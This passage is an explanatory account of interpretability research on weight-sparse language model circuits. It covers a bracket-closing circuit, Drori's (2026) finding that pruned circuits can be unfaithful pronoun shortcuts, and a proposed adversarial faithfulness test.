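One of Gao and colleagues' circuits passed a test of this kind. The circuit, which closes nested lists in Python, averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, so the model would close one bracket where it needed two. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

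In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories and got some worse results. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit needed only about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". Some nodes also did different jobs in the circuit and in the full model.

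Drori then used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the sentences used to find the circuit, the two people were always of opposite sexes. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun that matches the first name, which is correct, or the one opposite in sex to the second name, which works only when the two people's sexes differ. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that was accurate enough on the original sentences, but many of those circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when both people were of the same sex.

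These results count against the search for small circuits but not against sparse training, and Drori didn't test edits carried across bridges. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

A reply to the post proposes a harder test, in which an adversary puts back some of the removed nodes, choosing the ones that make the circuit perform worst. A search that removes many nodes at once can remove nodes whose effects cancel out, leaving a circuit that gets the right answer only because all of them are missing.
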